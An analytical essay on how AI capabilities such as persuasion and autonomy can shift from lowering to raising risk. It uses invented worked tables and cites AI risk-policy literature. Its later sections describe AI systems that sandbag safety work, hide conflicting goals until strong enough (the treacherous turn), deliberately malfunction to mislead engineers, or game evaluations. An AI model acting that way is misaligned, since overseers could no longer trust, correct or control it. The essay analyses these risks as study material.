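# Risk reversal and net-benefit reversal: two ways an AI capability can turn from helpful to harmful as its level rises

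## Two different claims about AI capabilities that turn harmful as they grow

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as write software, persuade people or finish a long task without help. People who work on AI policy often describe certain capabilities as good up to a point and dangerous beyond it, with persuasion and autonomy as the usual examples. A chatbot seems useful if it can talk someone out of a false belief, but not if it can talk anybody into anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, makes the general point that "the same capabilities that make these systems useful also create new risks".

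"Good up to a point" can mean two things. It can mean that danger grows with every step in capability, but the early steps bring so much good and so little danger that they are still worth taking (net-benefit reversal). Or it can mean that the early steps make the world safer and only the later ones make it more dangerous (risk reversal). The two claims are easy to confuse, probably because both end with a highly capable system that does more harm than good, and both suggest stopping somewhere in the middle. They differ on whether a modest amount of the capability is a safety measure or a danger that people accept for the sake of something else.

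### Terms, with an example

Suppose a town is deciding how fast its vehicles should be able to go. Their top speed represents the capability level, which for AI means how well a system can do a given kind of task.

Risk means the expected severe harm in the world, from all the sources being counted, when the capability is available at a given level. "Expected" means that each possible harm is weighted by its probability. Suppose a town counts deaths from traffic accidents and from illnesses that kill because the patient reaches the hospital too late. Before the town had motor vehicles, ten people a year died of such illnesses and nobody died in traffic accidents. Then the town gets slow vehicles. Each year, ambulances save four of the ten and accidents kill one person, so risk falls from ten deaths a year to seven. The four lives saved are the protective effect, the amount by which the capability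 lowers risk from other sources. The one accident death is the added harm, the part of risk that the capability itself creates. If the town had counted only traffic accidents, it would have missed the protective effect.

Vehicles also get people to work sooner and make deliveries cheaper. These are ordinary benefits, meaning good that the capability does other than by lowering risk. Net value is ordinary benefit minus risk, once someone has decided how much a unit of risk counts against a unit of ordinary benefit. Two residents who agree on the number of commuting hours saved and the number of deaths can still disagree about net value, because they may differ on how many saved hours make up for one death.

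The last term is the baseline, the situation we compare a capability level with. Suppose the town would have nine deaths a year at a higher speed limit. That is fewer than the ten it had without vehicles but more than the seven it has with slow ones. Whether the higher limit "reduces risk" depends on which baseline the speaker is using, and arguments about AI often have the same ambiguity.

### The two claims in figures

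The figures below are invented, and they count one unit of risk as heavily as one unit of ordinary benefit. In a net-benefit reversal, risk rises at every level while net value goes up and then down:

| Capability level | Risk | Ordinary benefit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Middle | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| High | 70 | 60 | −10 |

In a risk reversal, risk itself falls and then rises:

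| Capability level | Risk | Ordinary benefit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Middle | 12 | 50 | 38 |
| High | 70 | 60 | −10 |

The facts in the two tables differ only in the risk at the middle level, which is 25 in one and 12 in the other. Net value has the same shape in both, so someone who checks only whether the capability is worth having at each level cannot tell the tables apart.

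If we ignore the ordinary benefits, the first table gives no reason to move from the low level to the middle one, but the second still does, because its middle level is safer. The tables also differ when risk matters more. For a person who weights risk ten times as heavily, moving to the middle level in the first table lowers the net value from −180 to −200, so the case for moving up disappears. In the second table, the same move raises it from −180 to −70, which makes the case stronger than before. A cautious person and a relaxed one can therefore reasonably disagree about moving to the middle level in the first table, but both would go at least that far in the second.

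This also makes risk reversal the more demanding claim. A net-benefit reversal requires only that a capability be useful at low levels and very dangerous at high ones, which might be true of plenty of technologies. For a risk reversal, the capability must prevent more severe harm than it causes over some range of levels, and then stop doing so at higher levels.

### Differential technological development

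The question of whether a technology lowers risk has its own literature, on differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that lower risk relative to those that raise it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom thinks it is probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed, and for some technologies, such as destructive machines that copy themselves, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, so he argues that they should try to get the defences first. In biotechnology, for example, that means promoting vaccines, antibacterial drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long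 as possible.

Bostrom already separates risk from ordinary benefit. He considers developments that help attackers and defenders equally to be mostly "neutral" from a security perspective, but they may well have benefits unrelated to global security. A technology can therefore be well worth having even if it has no net effect on risk.

Bostrom grants that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, has dangers of its own, but he favours getting it early because it could help with other threats, for instance by advising on policy or speeding up the construction of defences. He is claiming a protective effect relative to a baseline in which superintelligence arrives later, because he holds that people will have to face its dangers at some point regardless. A reader who thinks humanity could do without superintelligence altogether would compare having it with never having it, and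 might reach a different conclusion from the same facts.

Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) developed the idea for researchers and policymakers in *Differential technology development*. They recommend considering whether to delay technologies that increase risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it: safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, gives examples of each in *Differential Technology Development*. A safety technology modifies the risky technology, as carbon capture does to a fossil-fuel power plant. A defensive technology, such as seat belts or airbags, reduces the danger without changing the risky technology. A substitute does the same job with less risk, as clean energy can do in place of fossil fuels. To show why order matters, Sandberg argues that there is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea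 voyages, and that if they had come first, they could have prevented the massive pandemics that followed in the New World.

None of this settles whether a technology is worth having, and Sandbrink and colleagues are fairly clear that they don't mean it to. They look for ways to reduce "a specific risk across a technology portfolio". The first version of *Differential technology development* presented this approach as a principle of responsible innovation, but the December 2023 revision calls it "one lens", a way of generating options that then need wider consideration. (The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach but keeps the focus on specific risks.) The wider consideration includes a technology's ordinary benefits.

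The middle level is worth having in both tables, but it lowers risk compared with the low level only in the second. A funder who wants to speed up risk-reducing technologies therefore does not know whether to pay for the capability if they have heard only that it is "good up to a point".

There is some reason to be wary when people say their technology belongs in the second table. Sandberg retells a story in which someone asked Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, whether the gun would make war more terrible, and Maxim answered that it would make war impossible. Sandberg has come across many such claims about new weapons and calls them false. Sandberg also thinks the approach works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and often both good and bad. This makes the approach harder to apply to AI.

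Fist, Burga and Hwang apply it to AI anyway in *Preparing for Launch*. They argue that many offensive capabilities have a defensive side. The skill that would let an AI system break into a computer network would also let it find and repair the weakness, and a good deal may depend on whether developers build the offensive or the defensive use first. If this is right, a capability's effect on risk depends partly on what else exists when the capability arrives.

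### Persuasion and autonomy

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do by talking or writing to them. One hope is that modestly persuasive AI will make people better informed. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* points to emerging evidence that conversational AI can counter misinformation and weaken belief in conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) says that if true claims persuade better than false ones even when the AI is free to lie, persuasive AI might help restore a shared set of facts. If they don't, bad actors could use it to mislead people on a large scale. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) adds that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals.

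The same researchers describe what could go wrong with systems that persuade better than any human expert. Influence could flow to whoever has the best system. Even if everybody had equal access, it could flow to the companies that build the systems and decide which positions they argue for. Swindlers and propagandists would no longer need large staffs. An AI system with aims of its own might win over the people whose job is to check it. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* extends the concern to systems that are far more persuasive than humans, widely available and not reliably truthful.

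These hopes belong partly to one account and partly to the other. A charity that raises more money gains an ordinary benefit, at least initially. A population that believes fewer falsehoods about vaccines might also be less exposed to a severe epidemic, which would be a protective effect. The baseline also matters. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so AI persuasion should be judged against the persuasion it replaces.

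Autonomy is how long and complicated a task an AI system can complete without a person's help. Systems built to work this way are called agents. At modest levels of autonomy, much of the hoped-for benefit is economic. Fist and colleagues imagine coding agents across the economy that raise productivity enormously, and some of that work could make computer systems safer, since AI can also find and patch weaknesses in software. But they point out that the same agents could search day and night for weaknesses in critical infrastructure to exploit.

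Other fears concern the agents themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that agents act without waiting for approval, so people have less chance to step in before a mistake does damage. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), people become less able to monitor, understand and correct agents as the agents grow more capable and get access to more tools. In that analysis, risk grows with the autonomy people grant, which is not quite the same as capability, because people can give a capable agent little autonomy.

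The most extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes in ways that people can no longer correct. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current capabilities are not enough for this, but that there is growing evidence of abilities that could undermine control. It also raises the possibility that people might deliberately release highly agentic systems, in which case loss of control would not require a system to escape.

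Everything so far is compatible with either table, for both persuasion and autonomy. Finding out which one fits requires first tracking risk and ordinary benefit separately and working out the capability level at which each changes direction. It then requires a mechanism, meaning a reason to expect that more of the capability would lower risk before raising it, and after that, evidence that this happens. There is little point in deciding whether to call either capability risk-reducing or risk-increasing, and over what range, until these steps are done.

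## Separating risk from benefit and finding where each one turns

We can tell the two accounts apart by plotting risk and net value against capability level and seeing which line changes direction, but we first need to agree on five things: what the level measures, which harms count, whose use counts, what the baseline is, and what stays the same as capability grows. Otherwise, two careful people can draw differently shaped risk lines for the same capability and both be right, because they are answering slightly different questions.

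### What to settle before drawing the lines

Researchers usually judge capability level with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn that a benchmark score may mix several abilities. They also prefer to assess whole systems, including the tools and interfaces around a model, because those affect what people can do with it.

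The choice of units matters less. Suppose someone relabels the levels so that 4 becomes 40 and 8 becomes 900. The lowest point of risk and the peak of net value are still there, in the same order, but at levels with new numbers. Only the steepness of the lines changes. Relabeling can therefore change whether risk "accelerates", but not whether it falls and then rises.

The choice of which harms to count can determine whether a risk reversal appears, before anyone looks at evidence. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a statistical model for monitoring AI risk, defines that risk as the expected magnitude of harm from an AI system's behaviour over a set period. This definition suits a regulator who wants to know how dangerous a product is, but it would hide a risk reversal because it leaves out the harm that the system prevents. The length of the period matters too, since a one-year total would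 not reflect the harm prevented by a defence that takes five years to build.

Loss of control raises a similar problem. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without large language models and then how much they add, but notes that loss of control has no such baseline. A world without AI has no risk of losing control of AI. Counting only this harm and comparing it with a world without AI therefore rules out a risk reversal in advance, because risk cannot fall below zero.

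A risk estimate also depends on whose use of the capability it counts. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) examines how AI helps with each step of a cyberattack, then how it helps defenders, before predicting which side will gain more. An analyst who considered only the attackers would have estimated the added harm and might easily mistake it for the overall risk. The number of users matters too. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that some accidents, such as harmful health advice, probably become more common as more people use a model. A company that relaxes its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones can therefore increase the total number of accidents, even if its model can do nothing that the rival's cannot.

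Baselines have caused the most trouble in practice. AI companies often assess marginal risk, the difference between the risk with their model and the risk at some baseline. Williams and colleagues list four baselines: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to comparisons with competitors.

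*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* identifies two possible baselines for measuring marginal risk, a world without modern AI and a world that already contains the riskiest available models. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. Under the second baseline, each new model can appear to add little risk while the total keeps rising, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes as a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers using this baseline especially bad policy for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because nobody can take them back after release.

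One remedy is a fixed baseline. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary safety rules, one test for dangerous biological and chemical capabilities is whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist whom a weapons team would "otherwise" have to recruit. A footnote gives as an example of "otherwise" a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

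The blog post *marginal risk is bs* argues that the concept of marginal risk has become an institution that justifies unacceptable risks. Simple arithmetic shows why someone might think so. If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 99.2%. Without one of them, the chance is still 96%, so each developer can truthfully say that it adds only about three percentage points.

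A fixed baseline also has a practical difficulty. Jackson and colleagues expect that as criminals and states build AI into their operations, data about attacks carried out without it will become scarce. Researchers would then have to recruit people for experiments with and without AI, instead of looking up how often harm occurred before.

Finally, people have to say what stays the same as capability grows. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that a system's effects depend on what it can do, what people permit it to do, who uses it and what safeguards surround it. If all four change at once, nobody can say how much of the change in risk came from capability. For instance, a new open-weight model may do more harm than an older model that ran only on its developer's servers partly because the developer cannot withdraw it.

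Developers tend to strengthen safeguards as their models improve, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two on risk. We can hold safeguards at today's standard, which shows the effect of capability alone, or let them improve as they probably would, which gives a better forecast. Either is fine if we say which we chose. Under Anthropic's policy, the company reports the risk that remains after its protections, so each report estimates the risk for one combination of capability and safeguards. If that estimate stays low from one report to the next, the capability may be harmless, or the safeguards may have kept up.

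### The formulas

With those matters settled, total risk at capability level c is:

R(c) = R0 + H(c) − P(c)

R0 is the risk at the baseline, H is the added harm and P is the protective effect. H and P are both zero when c is zero. Net value is:

V(c) = B(c) − wR(c)

B is ordinary benefit and w is the risk weight. A person with w = 2 wants two units of benefit to make up for each unit of risk.

Risk and net value can each have a turning point, the level at which one more step of capability stops helping and starts to hurt. Each can also have a return point, the higher level at which risk or net value is back to what it was without the capability. In the town with the new vehicles, the turning point would matter to a council deciding whether to raise the speed limit a little, and the return point to a resident wondering whether the town was better off without vehicles.

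Nobody can fill in these formulas with real numbers for persuasion or autonomy. Sienicki and Sienicki have the same problem when they write the gap between AI capability and human control as a subtraction. They say neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the result is "conceptual shorthand" unless someone supplies one. The formulas above are useful in the same limited way, because anyone who uses them has to say which term a claim is about.

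### Two illustrations

The next two cases are invented. In both, the baseline risk is 20, and the ordinary benefit at capability level c is 8c − c²/2 up to level 8 and stays at 32 after that. Early steps in capability therefore add the most benefit, later ones add less, and those past level 8 add none.

In Case A, the added harm is c²/2 and there is no protective effect. Case B has the same added harm, plus a protective effect of 4c. (Why a real capability might behave like this is a separate question, and it needs a mechanism.) With a risk weight of 1, the figures are:

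| Capability level | Ordinary benefit | Risk in A | Net value in A | Risk in B | Net value in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | −20 | 20 | −20 |
| 2 | 14 | 22 | −8 | 14 | 0 |
| 4 | 24 | 28 | −4 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | 30 | 38 | −8 | 14 | 16 |
| 8 | 32 | 52 | −20 | 20 | 12 |
| 10 | 32 | 70 | −38 | 30 | 2 |
| 12 | 32 | 92 | −60 | 44 | −12 |

Net value starts at −20 only because the world already contains 20 units of risk, so what matters is how it changes from there.

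Case A is a net-benefit reversal. Risk rises at every level, so it has no turning point. Up to level 8, net value is 8c − c² − 20. It peaks at level 4 and returns to its starting value at level 8.

Case B is a risk reversal. Risk is 20 − 4c + c²/2, which is lowest at level 4 and returns to 20 at level 8. Net value peaks at level 6 and then falls, returning to −20 at a level of about 12.9.

In Case B, the protective effect past level 5 is larger than the original 20 units of risk. This makes sense if H counts the harm the capability would do if nobody used it for defence, and P includes the part of that harm that defenders prevent, just as the town's ambulances also save people hit by other vehicles.

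Between levels 4 and 6 in Case B, each step adds risk but brings enough extra benefit to outweigh it, so the capability is still worth increasing. This happens whenever benefits are still growing at the point where risk is lowest. The slope of net value is B′ − wR′, where the prime marks mean the change per small step of capability. At the point of lowest risk, a small step leaves risk almost unchanged, so R′ is zero and net value rises at the rate B′. Net value peaks later, where B′ = wR′. If benefits had already stopped growing by level 4, the two turning points would coincide.

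Between levels 6 and 8, further increases do more harm than good, although risk is still lower than it was without the capability. From level 8 to about 12.9, risk is higher than it was without the capability, but a person with w = 1 would still rather have the capability than not.

Between levels 4 and 8, whether the capability "reduces risk" depends on the baseline, as it did with the town's higher speed limit. At level 7, risk is 16.5, which is 3.5 lower than without the capability but 4.5 higher than with a previous model at level 4.

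Comparing each model with the previous one is a good way to find a turning point, since it shows whether the latest step helped or hurt, but it is a poor way to judge the total. Suppose that in Case A a developer releases a new model every tenth of a level. No release adds more than 0.8 units of risk, but the eighty releases needed to reach level 8 add 32 units altogether.

### Changing the risk weight

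Now suppose a more cautious person weighs the same facts with w = 2. The peak of net value moves from level 4 to about 2.7 in Case A, and from level 6 to about 5.3 in Case B. Risk in Case B is still lowest at level 4, because the formula for risk doesn't include w.

If a turning point moves when people change how much risk matters to them, it is the turning point of net value, because the turning point of risk depends only on the facts and on which harms people have agreed to count.

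It helps to push the weight further and see where the peak of net value ends up:

| Risk weight | Peak of net value in A | Peak of net value in B | Lowest risk in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

In Case A, an extremely cautious person wants almost none of the capability, but in Case B the same person still wants to go to level 4. So anyone who claims that a modest amount of some capability makes the world safer should expect even people who care only about risk to want that amount. If those people would prefer none, either the claim is false or they disagree about the facts.

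The test works less well in the other direction, because a peak in net value can stay at the same level for reasons unrelated to risk. For example, if a capability's benefits grow by 8 per level until level 5 and then stop growing, while risk rises as in Case A, net value peaks at level 5 for both w = 1 and w = 1.5. The peak moves only when w goes above 1.6. Someone who tried two similar weights could mistake this for a turning point in risk, so it is safer to try very different ones.

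In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) works through a case in which only the valuation changes. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance per year of killing everyone, and asks how many years people should run it. The model varies length of use rather than capability, but the trade-off has the same form. The total risk of extinction rises the longer the AI runs, so no length of use makes people safer.

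In the model, people should keep running the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. This threshold is the growth rate divided by the annual risk of extinction. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is now worth about six times a year's consumption. How quickly that ratio rises to ten depends on how fast extra consumption loses value to people as they become richer. Under one standard assumption, consumption must first grow 55-fold, so people should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under another, in which extra consumption loses value faster, they should stop after four and a half years and accept a 4% chance.

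The stopping point moves from 40 years to four and a half when only the valuation changes and the growth rate and danger stay the same, so it is a turning point of net value. New facts can move it too. If the chance of extinction is 2% a year, Jones's rule is never to start, because 10% growth divided by 2% risk is five, and a year of life is already worth six.

How people value the future can have a similar effect. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a planner who cares less about later years than earlier ones. For such a planner, the early gains from faster growth may outweigh the loss from extinction, even if extinction is certain to come eventually. A planner who gives later years more weight could reject faster growth under the same forecast.

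### What net value cannot show

Steepening risk is enough to make net value peak, although the peak is often attributed to benefits running out. In Case A, net value peaks at level 4, long before benefits level off. If benefits instead grew by 8 per level forever, net value would still peak, at level 8, because each level adds more risk than the last and eventually adds more risk than benefit.

Benefits that flatten are also enough to create a turning point. In Jones's model, the danger is the same every year, and people stop because extra consumption becomes less valuable to them than staying alive. If benefits and risk both rise in straight lines, there is no turning point, and the capability is worth having either at every level or at none.

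As the earlier tables showed, the two kinds of reversal can produce the same shape of net value, and they can even produce identical figures. A third capability, with the risk of Case A but benefits 4c higher at every level, illustrates this. For a person with w = 1, its net value equals that of Case B at every level, with the same peak at 6 and the same return near 12.9. Yet one of these two capabilities makes the world safer up to level 4, while the other makes it more dangerous from the first step. A survey that asked only how much of each capability people wanted could not distinguish the two unless respondents differed in how much they cared about risk.

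### Whether lower risk is just another benefit

Someone might object that separating risk from benefit only changes the labels. Preventing an epidemic and raising incomes are both good, and a sensible person adds up the good and subtracts the bad. On this view, it makes no difference whether preventing an epidemic counts as a benefit or as a reduction in risk.

The objection is basically right for one person making one decision with a fixed risk weight. But the protective effect enters net value as wP, while ordinary benefit enters as B, so raising the risk weight w increases the contribution of the protective effect without changing that of ordinary benefit. The distinction therefore matters when people disagree about the weight or are unsure of it.

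In Jones's second model, people choose once between adopting the AI, with some chance that everyone dies at once, and doing without it. Using the more risk-averse assumption from before, Jones calculates that they should accept a chance of up to 4.9% in return for 10% annual growth. If the AI instead delivered infinite consumption immediately, the limit would rise to only 7.1%, because people who are already rich gain little from further riches. If it delivered 10% growth and also halved the ordinary death rate, the limit would be 29.0%. Jones explains that fewer deaths are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so they don't lose their value as people get richer.

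Giving more weight to the future sharpens the contrast, because it makes people more cautious if the AI has no effect on ordinary deaths and much less cautious if the AI halves them. In the version with infinite consumption, the acceptable chance of extinction falls from 7.1% to 3.1% in the first case and rises from 30.4% to 91.2% in the second. Someone who counted income and longer life together as "benefits" could not have predicted this difference. The 91.2% figure comes from a discount rate very close to zero, and Jones does not offer any of these figures as precise advice.

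People can disagree about what counts as risk. Jones treats the death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent, because each person faces the same chance of dying, but acknowledges that many people feel they are not. For someone who counts only catastrophes as severe harm, a cure for cancer is an ordinary benefit, however many lives it saves. Everyone needs to use the same list of harms and keep it unchanged throughout the analysis.

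### Putting an item in the wrong column

Suppose an analyst studying Case B counts protection as a benefit, moving the 4c from the risk column to the benefit column. This turns Case B into the third capability described above. At w = 1, net value is unchanged at every level, so the mistake is easy to miss. At level 4, the report now shows risk rising from 20 to 28, when it has actually fallen from 20 to 12. A funder looking for risk-reducing technologies would reject the capability.

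The analyst's figures would also mislead cautious readers. With w = 2, they put the best level at 4 instead of 5.3. With w = 10, they put it at 1.1 instead of 4.4, so the people who care most about safety would stop at a more dangerous level than necessary.

The opposite mistake is to subtract benefits from risk, which makes a capability look safer than it is. If a charity uses persuasive AI to raise money and an analyst subtracts that money from the risk, the risk line may dip even though no severe harm has become less likely.

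Double counting is a different error, in which the analyst adds the protective effect to the benefits without removing it from the risk figures. In Case B with w = 1, this moves the apparent peak of net value from level 6 to level 8, where risk has already returned to its starting value. It also moves the apparent return point from about 12.9 to about 19.3.

Double counting can also happen within the risk figures. An analyst may estimate the added harm from records of successful cyberattacks, then subtract the attacks that AI-assisted defenders stopped. But the records already leave out failed attacks, so this removes them twice. In Case B, the result would be a risk of −12 at level 8, which is recognizable as a mistake because expected harm can't be negative. With a larger R0, the total would stay positive and the error would be much harder to notice.

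Some real documents count reductions in risk as benefits. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic estimates the risks from its models and then lists the benefits of remaining a leading AI company. Some are ordinary benefits, such as discounts for charities and tools for genomics research. Others are ways to reduce risk, such as developing protections that other companies can copy and advising governments on AI's dangers. The company judges its risks to be low and concludes that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test".

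That is a claim about net value, and counting risk-reducing items as benefits is a reasonable way to make one. A reader who wants to know whether Anthropic's work lowers total risk has to take those items out of the benefits and weigh them against the harms. The report doesn't settle that question. A separate section says the company may be speeding up AI development in general and that it "isn't obvious" whether this raises or lowers risk overall.

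Anthropic may also be counting some effects twice. Its list of benefits includes methods it developed to stop people from getting around a model's restrictions. It uses such methods on its own models, so they should already have lowered the risk estimates for those models. They can also count as benefits, but only for their effect on other companies' models. Anthropic says the section concentrates on its impacts beyond those of the industry as a whole, but it gives no figures that would let a reader check for overlap. The company has since published another report, and the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is pleased that it covers both absolute and marginal risk.

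### Whether a capability has a risk curve at all

A deeper objection is that R(c) does not exist. Jackson and colleagues write that capabilities "should be viewed as risk sources, not risks in themselves". For harm to occur, someone has to intend it or make a mistake, they need access to the system, and the target has to be vulnerable, so a better score on a test of hacking ability doesn't translate directly into damage. If so, level 6 has no single amount of risk, just as 60 kilometres an hour has no single number of deaths, because the number depends on the roads and how many people are driving.

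The objection is correct about capabilities in the abstract. But the town could still work out how many deaths to expect at each top speed on its own roads, with its own drivers and ambulances. Similarly, R(c) is short for the risk at level c with a particular set of users, permissions and safeguards, and the curve changes when those change.

Suppose that in Case B the capability becomes available to many more attackers, doubling the added harm from c²/2 to c², while the protective effect stays at 4c. The lowest point of risk moves from level 4 to level 2, and the return point from level 8 to level 4. If the defenders then lose access entirely, the protective effect disappears and risk rises from the first step, as in Case A. Because these changes occur while the system's abilities stay the same, a statement such as "this capability reduces risk up to level 4" is incomplete without the conditions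 under which it holds.

This also affects who can act on the result. If a change in access can move the turning point from 4 to 2, another change might raise it, and making that change may be easier than persuading developers to stop at a particular level. An analyst who treats the curve as a fixed property of the technology would miss this option.

This reply only partly answers the objection, because rising capability can change the conditions themselves. Jackson and colleagues note that advanced AI can make new kinds of attack possible and shift the balance between attackers and defenders. They add that standard Bayesian networks, a common modelling tool, cannot directly represent such feedback. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A safety test that worked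 well at level 3 may therefore miss a good deal at level 7, even if the test is unchanged.

The best way to handle this is probably to assume the same test, access rules and monitoring at each capability level, and to count any loss in their effectiveness as added harm. This makes the curve harder to estimate, because evidence from modest systems may be of little use in predicting how well the same precautions will work on much more capable ones.

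## Looking for a reason that risk would fall before it rises

Case B was a risk reversal only because of its invented formulas. Anyone who claims that a real capability has a risk reversal needs to identify a mechanism that would make risk fall before it rises.

One more step of capability lowers risk when it adds more protection than harm (P′ > H′ in the notation above). This can be true at low levels and false at high ones if protection comes early and then levels off, or if most of the harm starts late, as in Case B.

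The levelling off is usually easier to explain. In the town, once every patient reaches the hospital in time, faster ambulances save no more patients, but extra speed still makes crashes deadlier. Many protective effects probably have a similar limit. The early fall is harder to explain, because a skill often becomes useful for harm at about the same level as it becomes useful for protection.

### A sweet spot for safety work

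Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, describes one way that harm might start only at higher levels of capability. In a 2025 essay, he argues for using AI to strengthen three abilities: developing more capable AI safely, judging how dangerous it is, and holding back when necessary. He uses "sweet spot" for the range in which AI systems are capable enough to radically improve these abilities, assuming people can get that work out of them, but have no way to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken.

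Each condition sets a threshold. If AI becomes very useful for safety work at level 4 and able to disempower humanity at level 7, the sweet spot runs from 4 to 7. Better computer security and monitoring might extend it to 8, and AI could help with both. But if the dangerous ability arrived at level 3, there would be no sweet spot. Carlsmith accepts that the dangerous ability might arrive first.

Carlsmith calls the sweet spot between levels 4 and 7 "much scarier" than earlier levels, so he is not claiming that risk is lowest there. Systems in the sweet spot are closer to being able to disempower humanity, and perhaps only the precautions stop them. They could probably also speed up AI development a great deal if used for that.

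To see how such a dangerous place could be worth stopping in, we need to separate the risk of being at a level from the risk of passing beyond it. Suppose that each year in the sweet spot carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, compared with 0.2% at an earlier level. Moving on to far more capable systems carries a further, one-off chance of 20%. Each year of AI-assisted safety work in the sweet spot cuts that 20% by a quarter, while a year of slower work at the earlier level cuts it by only a twentieth. With these invented figures, the choices look like this:

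| Plan | Chance of catastrophe while waiting | Chance on moving on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on at once | 0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Wait three years at the earlier level | 0.6% | 17.1% | 17.6% |
| Wait three years in the sweet spot | 3.0% | 8.4% | 11.2% |

Waiting in the sweet spot is five times as dangerous per year as waiting earlier, and it is still the safest of these plans.

Whether this is a risk reversal depends on what R(c) covers. If it covers only the harm that occurs while AI stays at level c, risk goes up when AI enters the sweet spot. If it also covers what happens afterwards, risk goes down. The first measure is relevant to someone who wants AI development to stop for good, and the second to someone who expects it to continue.

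Some safety work could lower the first figure too. For example, Carlsmith proposes cheap, rapid diagnostic tests and better disease surveillance as defences against biological attacks by AI, but these would also help against attacks by people and against natural epidemics. If AI provided enough of this protection, risk might fall even while AI stayed in the sweet spot, though his two conditions don't guarantee that.

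Carlsmith also doubts that people could use the sweet spot for long. AI might advance so quickly that they pass straight through it. In the example, a month of safety work instead of three years would reduce the 20% chance only to 19.5%. AI systems seeking power might also do safety work badly on purpose while doing other work well. People could then move on believing the danger had fallen to 8.4% when it was still close to 20%.

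There is also a practical objection to hurrying towards the sweet spot and then stopping there. Carlsmith points out that people who hurry and promise to slow down at the last moment invite doubts about whether they will. Slowing down earlier might give them practice.

### The treacherous turn

In the sweet spot, people know that greater danger lies ahead, but *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which they don't. Self-driving cars have fewer accidents as they become smarter, and military robots kill fewer bystanders, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment. It behaves better and better as its intelligence grows, so they let it out, and it turns against them.

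Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. In his words, "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous".

The fall in car accidents is real but differs from the fall in Case B. Clumsy systems add harm by making mistakes, and this added harm falls as the systems improve and make fewer of them. If we start from a world without such systems, risk may rise when the first clumsy ones appear, fall as they improve and rise again at the turn. Risk falls from the start only if even the first systems are safer than the people they replace.

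For the general system, how risk changes with capability depends on the system's goals. If they don't conflict with what people want, the main danger, apart from misuse, is mistakes. Risk then falls as the system becomes more competent, and its goals give no reason to expect a later rise.

Suppose instead that the system has goals that conflict with people's and hides them until it is strong enough to win. While it is weak, it cooperates and makes fewer mistakes, so the harm it does at that level falls. But the risk of going past that level does not fall, and may grow as people learn to trust the system and give it more power.

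The system doesn't even need to care about its own survival. Bostrom imagines one that expects its makers to replace it with a successor that has similar goals. It deliberately malfunctions in an interesting or reassuring way, the engineers think they have learned something, and they trust the successor more. In that case, a failure that people noticed and dealt with would have made them less safe.

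Bostrom's other route to the turn needs no deception at the beginning. In his example, a system has the goal of making its sponsor happy, and for a long time the only way it can find to do this is to give useful answers and earn money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to work out that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its earlier good behaviour was sincere, and risk at the lower levels may have been as low as it looked. The goal was wrong from the start, but only a more capable system could pursue it in a harmful way.

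These invented figures show how a real turning point can stay hidden:

| Capability level | Harm from mistakes | Expected harm from a takeover | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 1 | 60 | 61 |

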